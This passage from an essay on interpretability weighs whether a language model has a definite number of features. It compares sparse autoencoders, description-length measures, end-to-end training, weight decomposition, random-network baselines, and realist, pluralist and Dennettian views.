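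This experiment had a correct number of features throughout, but most of the methods did not find it. New kinds of evidence can also reveal a difference that existing evidence does not show. *Causality Is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same. Only a magnet distinguishes them. Researchers who have studied only activations may likewise be missing a difference that another kind of evidence would reveal.

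But we can be ignorant of a number only if something fixes it. In the synthetic experiment, the list from which the researchers built the data fixed it. Nobody built GPT-2's activations from a list, so anyone who says that we merely don't know how many features GPT-2 has must explain what fixes that number. Peng and colleagues propose that it is the number of directions in the most economical exact description, if one exists. Real dictionaries leave some error, so a measure of economy that tolerates error would apply more widely.

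### The shortest description

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose such a measure, called description length. It is the total number of bits used when an SAE encodes a network's activations for someone who must rebuild them to within an agreed error. The sender first transmits the dictionary, then the names and strengths of the active latents for each activation. By this measure, the best SAE is the one that uses the fewest bits.

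A longer dictionary can reduce the number of active latents, but each name then takes more bits. If k of m latents are active and each strength takes B bits, the message for one activation takes at most about

k(B + log₂m)

For an SAE on GPT-2 small with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active, and 7 bits per strength, this comes to about 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 numbers of the activation directly would take 5,376 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues also consider a dictionary with a separate latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, and report a figure of 13,993 bits for it. Their formula gives about 2,006 bits. The published figure comes from multiplying two terms that the formula adds.

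None of these figures includes the bits needed to send the dictionary. If each of a billion activations had its own latent, naming one would take only about 30 bits, far fewer than 1,405, so memorising the data would easily give the shorter description if we didn't count the dictionary. But storing each latent's direction for GPT-2 small takes 6,144 bits, at 8 bits for each of 768 numbers, so memorising takes many more bits once the dictionary is counted.

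We can count bits the same way for the coloured shapes. Suppose the nine inputs are equally common and every strength is 1, so the strengths need no bits. The number of bits per input still depends on the code the sender and receiver agreed on.

| What the code transmits | Bits per input, six latents | Bits per input, nine latents | Nine latents become cheaper after |
|---|---|---|---|
| on or off for each latent separately, compressed as far as possible | 5.51 | 4.53 | about 19,000 inputs |
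| which two of the six, or which one of the nine, are active | 3.91 | 3.17 | about 25,000 inputs |
| one colour and one shape, or one combination | 3.17 | 3.17 | never |

In the middle row, picking one of the 15 pairs that six latents can form takes log₂15 = 3.91 bits per input, while picking one of nine latents takes log₂9 = 3.17 bits. The nine-latent dictionary also has three more directions, which take 18,432 bits to store once, so its total is smaller only after about 25,000 inputs. But 6 of the 15 pairs, such as red with blue, never occur. If the code excludes them, both dictionaries need 3.17 bits per input, and the six-latent total is 18,432 bits smaller for any number of inputs.

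A realist can reply that we should also look for the best code, which would use the rule "one colour and one shape" because stating it takes very few bits. This is a good reply, and it favours six latents over nine, but applied consistently it doesn't lead to six either. If the SAE's constant vector is the activation for a red circle, four latents are enough: "blue instead of red", "green instead of red", "square instead of circle" and "triangle instead of circle". They reconstruct all nine activations perfectly, and the sender stores five vectors, including the constant, instead of six. Few people would conclude that the network represents blue and green but not red.

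The result for "lion" and "starts with L" depends on the code in the same way. "Starts with L" occurred without "lion" on 20% of inputs and with it on 10%. A code that treats each latent separately uses 1.35 bits per input for the faithful dictionary and 1.19 for the absorbing one. A code that includes "lion" only when "starts with L" is active uses 1.16 bits for the faithful dictionary, which makes it the shorter description. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that a hierarchical code of this kind is always shorter than one with separate latents for the child and for the parent's remaining cases. Description length can therefore correct the bias towards absorption, but only if the code allows for hierarchies.

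It can also limit splitting. Suppose features A and B each occur on 10% of inputs. An SAE can have one latent for each feature, or three latents for A alone, B alone and both together. The three-latent version always has fewer active latents on average. But if A and B are independent, it takes 0.95 bits per input, slightly more than the 0.94 for two latents. If A and B occur together on 5% of inputs, the three-latent version takes only 0.86 bits, while the two-latent version still takes 0.94.

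This rule is sensible for compression, but it makes the number of features depend on the text. The number would change from two to three when the inputs became more correlated, even if the network processed every input exactly as before.

Some evidence suggests that short descriptions pick out sensible parts. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits and compared the ones that had the same reconstruction error. The sparsest had latents resembling whole digits, the densest had latents for small fragments, and the one with the shortest description had latents for pen strokes. They also cite synthetic experiments by researchers at Anthropic in which a related measure bounced at the dictionary size that matched the correct number of features.

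Even so, the analyst has to decide how much error to allow, and allowing less error can require more latents. Description length selects a number once the analyst has fixed the error, the text and the code. That weakens premise 3, but the number still depends on those choices.

### Counting what the network uses

A short description of activations is also not necessarily a short description of what the network does with them. Bushnaq and colleagues would ideally minimise the description length of the whole computation, from input to output, and they say their measures are only proxies for this. They know of no general measure of how simple a piece of computation is. But if a representational state has to play a part in producing behaviour, its effects should help determine the count.

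Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with this aim in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. They replaced the original activation with the SAE's output and penalised changes in the network's predictions. A second version also penalised changes in the activations of later layers. The table compares these two end-to-end types with an ordinary SAE on one layer of GPT-2 small. All three started with 46,080 latents.

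| What the SAE has to preserve | Active latents per token | Latents in use | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| the activation | 69 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| the predictions | 28 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| the predictions and later activations | 37 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The three SAEs harm the predictions by similar amounts, but one uses 11,000 more latents than another. Ordinary SAEs apparently use many latents to represent differences that hardly affect the output. This is a good reason to prefer the end-to-end counts if we want to know what the network uses.

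But preserving the predictions is not enough to identify a single list of features. SAEs trained only on the predictions learned quite different features from different seeds, while the other two types learned similar features across seeds. The prediction-only SAEs also changed the activations of later layers much more, so the network was reaching its predictions through different computations. The version that preserves later activations is therefore the better guide to the network's own states.

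Its count still depends on the training settings. In another layer, the number of latents in use fell from 18,000 to 15,000 when Braun and colleagues raised the sparsity penalty, although the predictions also became somewhat worse. Raising the learning rate, which is not a fact about GPT-2, can reduce the number for any of the three types with little harm to the balance between sparsity and prediction loss.

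Causal importance also comes in degrees. Even the latents that vary between seeds have some effect on GPT-2's predictions, so an analyst who wants a count has to decide how small an effect to ignore.

The weight decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues comes closer to a number that the analyst doesn't choose, because roughly 7,000 pieces stayed in use however many were available. But the pieces varied between seeds, and whole pieces matched even less well than the vectors that make them up. The closest matches between whole pieces had an average cosine similarity of 0.28, compared with 0.01 before training.

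If all the good decompositions of a network had about 7,000 parts, that number could be a fact about the network even if no particular list of parts was. Premise 1 allows for this. But researchers would have to show that the number also stays the same when they change the penalties, and the published comparison varies only the capacity.

There is also a question about what to treat as one part. Every piece in this method is the simplest kind of matrix, one that reads a single direction and writes a single direction. A mechanism that works with a whole plane therefore needs at least two pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues have a procedure for grouping pieces that the network tends to need together, which again minimises a description length. Suppose there are k pieces and two of them are equally common. If p is the probability that the network needs one when it needs the other, the procedure merges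 them when

α < (p / (1 − p)) · (log₂k) / 2

The analyst chooses α, and nothing obvious about the network favours one value over another. With 7,000 pieces, two pieces are merged if p is above 14% when α = 1, but only if p is above 61% when α = 10. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune α carefully, because the individual pieces were already easy to interpret.

Researchers also choose how strict to make the causal test. The average KL divergence between the original and altered predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for the most damaging combination of removals, and 40.2 after 320 steps. Many pieces that seem unnecessary after a short search can therefore matter in combination.

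The strictest test isn't clearly the right one either. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a theoretical case in which the search exploits tiny effects from circuits that play almost no part in the normal computation. Treating all those circuits as necessary would make the description much longer and only slightly more accurate. They suggest judging which circuits are necessary by the removals researchers are likely to perform in practice. That is reasonable advice for someone using the method, but it makes the count depend on the analyst's purposes again.

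### The network or its inputs?

A list of features could describe the network's input text rather than anything the network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers and trained SAEs on the resulting activations. A language model then used an automatically generated description of each latent to judge which marked tokens had actually activated it.

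In the larger models, these judgements were about as accurate for random networks as for trained ones. Accuracy fell to roughly chance when Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred. The descriptions therefore depended on regularities in the text, but not on anything the network had learned. This may be because text is itself sparse. Most words are rare, and even a random network turns different words into different activations, so an SAE can find latents for particular words.

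Trained networks differed from random ones in one respect. Their latents responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers than in earlier ones, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. The latents of random networks stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth. Like the collapse of the stable group in Gerasimov and colleagues' random GPT-2, this difference suggests that some of a trained network's features come from training.

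We can't count a trained network's features by subtracting those also found in a random network, because a feature can be present in both the inputs and the trained network. For example, a trained network may represent the word "lion" and make good use of that representation even though a random network also preserves the difference between "lion" and other words. The comparison shows which features had to be learned, but a network can also use features that didn't.

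Korznikov and colleagues also made part of the SAE random while leaving the language model unchanged. In one version, every decoder direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. In others, the decoder directions or the encoder directions were frozen. On layers of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, the partly random SAEs did almost as well as fully trained ones. They scored 0.87 for automatic descriptions, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, 0.69 compared with 0.72 for classifying text with a few latents, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 for changing one fact without disturbing others.

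A rough calculation suggests that such a dictionary could do well on all these tests while containing a match for almost none of the network's features. The SAEs for Gemma had 73,728 latents in 2,304 dimensions. If the starting directions are uniformly random, the closest one to any given feature typically has a cosine of about 0.09 with it. A latent that can turn by at most 37 degrees can then reach a cosine of only about 0.67 with the feature, just below the usual threshold for a match.

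This result extends premise 2. Good reconstruction does not single out one decomposition, and neither do good descriptions or success at editing the network's knowledge, at least as researchers now measure them. The result also weakens the argument that if a method's latents are useful, the method must have found the network's own features.

### What agreement between methods would show

In the early twentieth century, the physicist Jean Perrin compared about a dozen ways of estimating the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance. The methods drew on phenomena as different as the jiggling of particles in water and the blue of the sky, yet they gave roughly the same number. This agreement would have been an extraordinary coincidence if molecules did not exist, and it convinced many of the remaining sceptics.

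Similar agreement about a neural network would be strong evidence against premise 3, even if nobody could yet explain what fixed the number. Comparing totals would also partly avoid Mace's problem of how to tell when two methods have found the same thing, because researchers wouldn't have to match the items one by one.

But the methods would have to measure the same quantity. SAEs count directions in the activations of one layer, while weight decomposition counts pieces of matrices throughout a network, so the two could give different numbers even if both were perfect. The methods would also need different weaknesses. All the SAEs in a comparison may be built on the assumptions that features are directions and that few are active at once, so their results could agree because they share the same error.

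The methods might also agree because they share inputs. If they all analyse activations from the same text, they could all be counting something in the text. A convincing test would use several collections of text and include a version of the network with random weights. If the methods agreed on one number for the trained network and a different number for the random one, the text alone could hardly explain the result.

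Existing comparisons show partial overlap at best. Braun and colleagues compared an ordinary SAE with one that preserves predictions and later activations. Many of the directions were similar, but a second group was very different, so the two methods share some directions but give different counts.

Methods may also agree about something other than features, such as algorithms. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* cites evidence that the algorithms some circuits carry out stay much the same during training and across model sizes, while the components that implement them change. It recommends treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis and testing it against larger and smaller units. If methods agreed about algorithms but not about features, a network might have a definite number of algorithms but no definite number of features.

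### What "the network has N states" could mean

Realists think a network has its own divisions and that a good method should find them. Sharkey and colleagues express this aim by asking how to carve a network "at its joints", a metaphor that goes back to Plato. On this view, "the network has N such states" is true for exactly one value of N, whether or not anyone ever discovers it. A realist can accept several correct lists of states if they all have the same length.

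Peng and colleagues have the clearest realist proposal, because their theory specifies what N would be. But a realist still has to explain why the most economical description should also be the one the network uses. This is a serious problem because the four latents for coloured shapes are economical but leave out red and circle. In particular cases, evidence about what later layers respond to could show that the network uses a given description, and the experiments on weekdays do this fairly well.

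Another view is that a network has a definite number of states only relative to a chosen grain. On this view, "the network has N states" is incomplete, just as "the mountain range has N summits" is incomplete without a minimum height for a summit. A complete statement would name the layer, the text, the permitted error and the kind of part being counted. It could then be true or false, and the answer could surprise researchers.

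Williams and colleagues defend a related view called explanatory pluralism, which holds that different explanatory aims may need different models of the same system. They point out that a neuron's firing is a single activity at one level of description and a process involving many ion channels at another. On this view, feature splitting is no more puzzling than the fact that neurons have parts. But biologists can count both neurons and ion channels, so a system with several levels of description may still have a number at each level.

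This view can also preserve much of what realists want, because how N changes with the grain is a fact about the network. Once the permitted error is small enough to separate the seven days of the week, reducing it further doesn't produce an eighth. But for a concept that fills a circle evenly, the number of latents needed to tile it keeps rising as the permitted error shrinks. We have much better reason to attribute a number to the network if it stays the same over a wide range of grains than if it changes with the analyst's setting.

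Pragmatists care less about whether the divisions belong to the network. Paulo and Belrose lean this way, as do Leask and colleagues when they advise matching dictionary size to the task. Williams and colleagues do too when they propose judging decompositions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention. For a thorough pragmatist, "the network has N states" is a loose way of saying that a dictionary of N latents was useful for its purpose.

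A useful dictionary is often all an engineer needs. Its usefulness still needs explaining, because a dictionary that reliably predicts the effects of interventions presumably captures something about the network. The partly random SAEs also show that a dictionary can easily be useful on current tests. If almost any dictionary is useful on these tests, usefulness is little help in choosing N.

Dennett's essay "Real Patterns" (1991) takes a position between realism and pragmatism. Dennett holds that a pattern in some data is real if there is a description of the data that is shorter than listing them piece by piece. The description may leave some of the data as noise. Two people can therefore find different patterns in the same data, a simple one that leaves a lot of noise and a more complicated one that leaves less. Both patterns can be real, and there need be no further fact about which is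 the true one.

By this test, the four-latent, six-latent and nine-latent dictionaries for the coloured shapes all describe real patterns, because each is far shorter than a long list of activations. A dictionary with a separate latent for every activation in a varied collection would fail, because it would be no shorter than the list. Ayonrinde and colleagues use description length to choose one dictionary, whereas Dennett uses it to decide which patterns are real. On Dennett's view, "the network has N states" can be true for several values of N at once, provided each belongs to a different real pattern, and false for many others.

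Smith raises a doubt that would remain even if researchers agreed on N. Smith thinks there is good evidence for the weak form of the feature hypothesis, which holds that networks represent some or many features as directions. The strong form holds that they represent all or nearly all features this way. In a 2024 exchange with a commenter, Smith said that the strong form seems to predict that a large, well-tuned SAE will converge on a single set of features, and knew of no evidence for this even in toy models. Synthetic experiments have since produced such evidence. In one of Korznikov and colleagues' tests, for example, TopK recovered the features almost perfectly. For real networks, the evidence for convergence mostly concerns common features.

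Smith's main objection resembles the point about tacit beliefs. A system can act on information that it doesn't store as a separate state, which Dennett called tacit representation. A chess player has to know how knights move, but the player's brain need not contain a statement of the rule, because habits and shortcuts could produce the same moves. Conversely, a network might have a separate state that keeps count of steps in an internal procedure, and this state would belong on the list even though it stands for nothing in the input or output.

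Smith's clearest case is AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind that chooses moves partly by searching through many possible continuations. Suppose it chooses one move over another because the positions that follow turn out better on average over a long search. The program must at some point register which move it has chosen, but the reason for the choice may not exist as a state in any part of the search, only in the search as a whole. In that case, even an exact count of AlphaZero's explicit states would leave out the reason.
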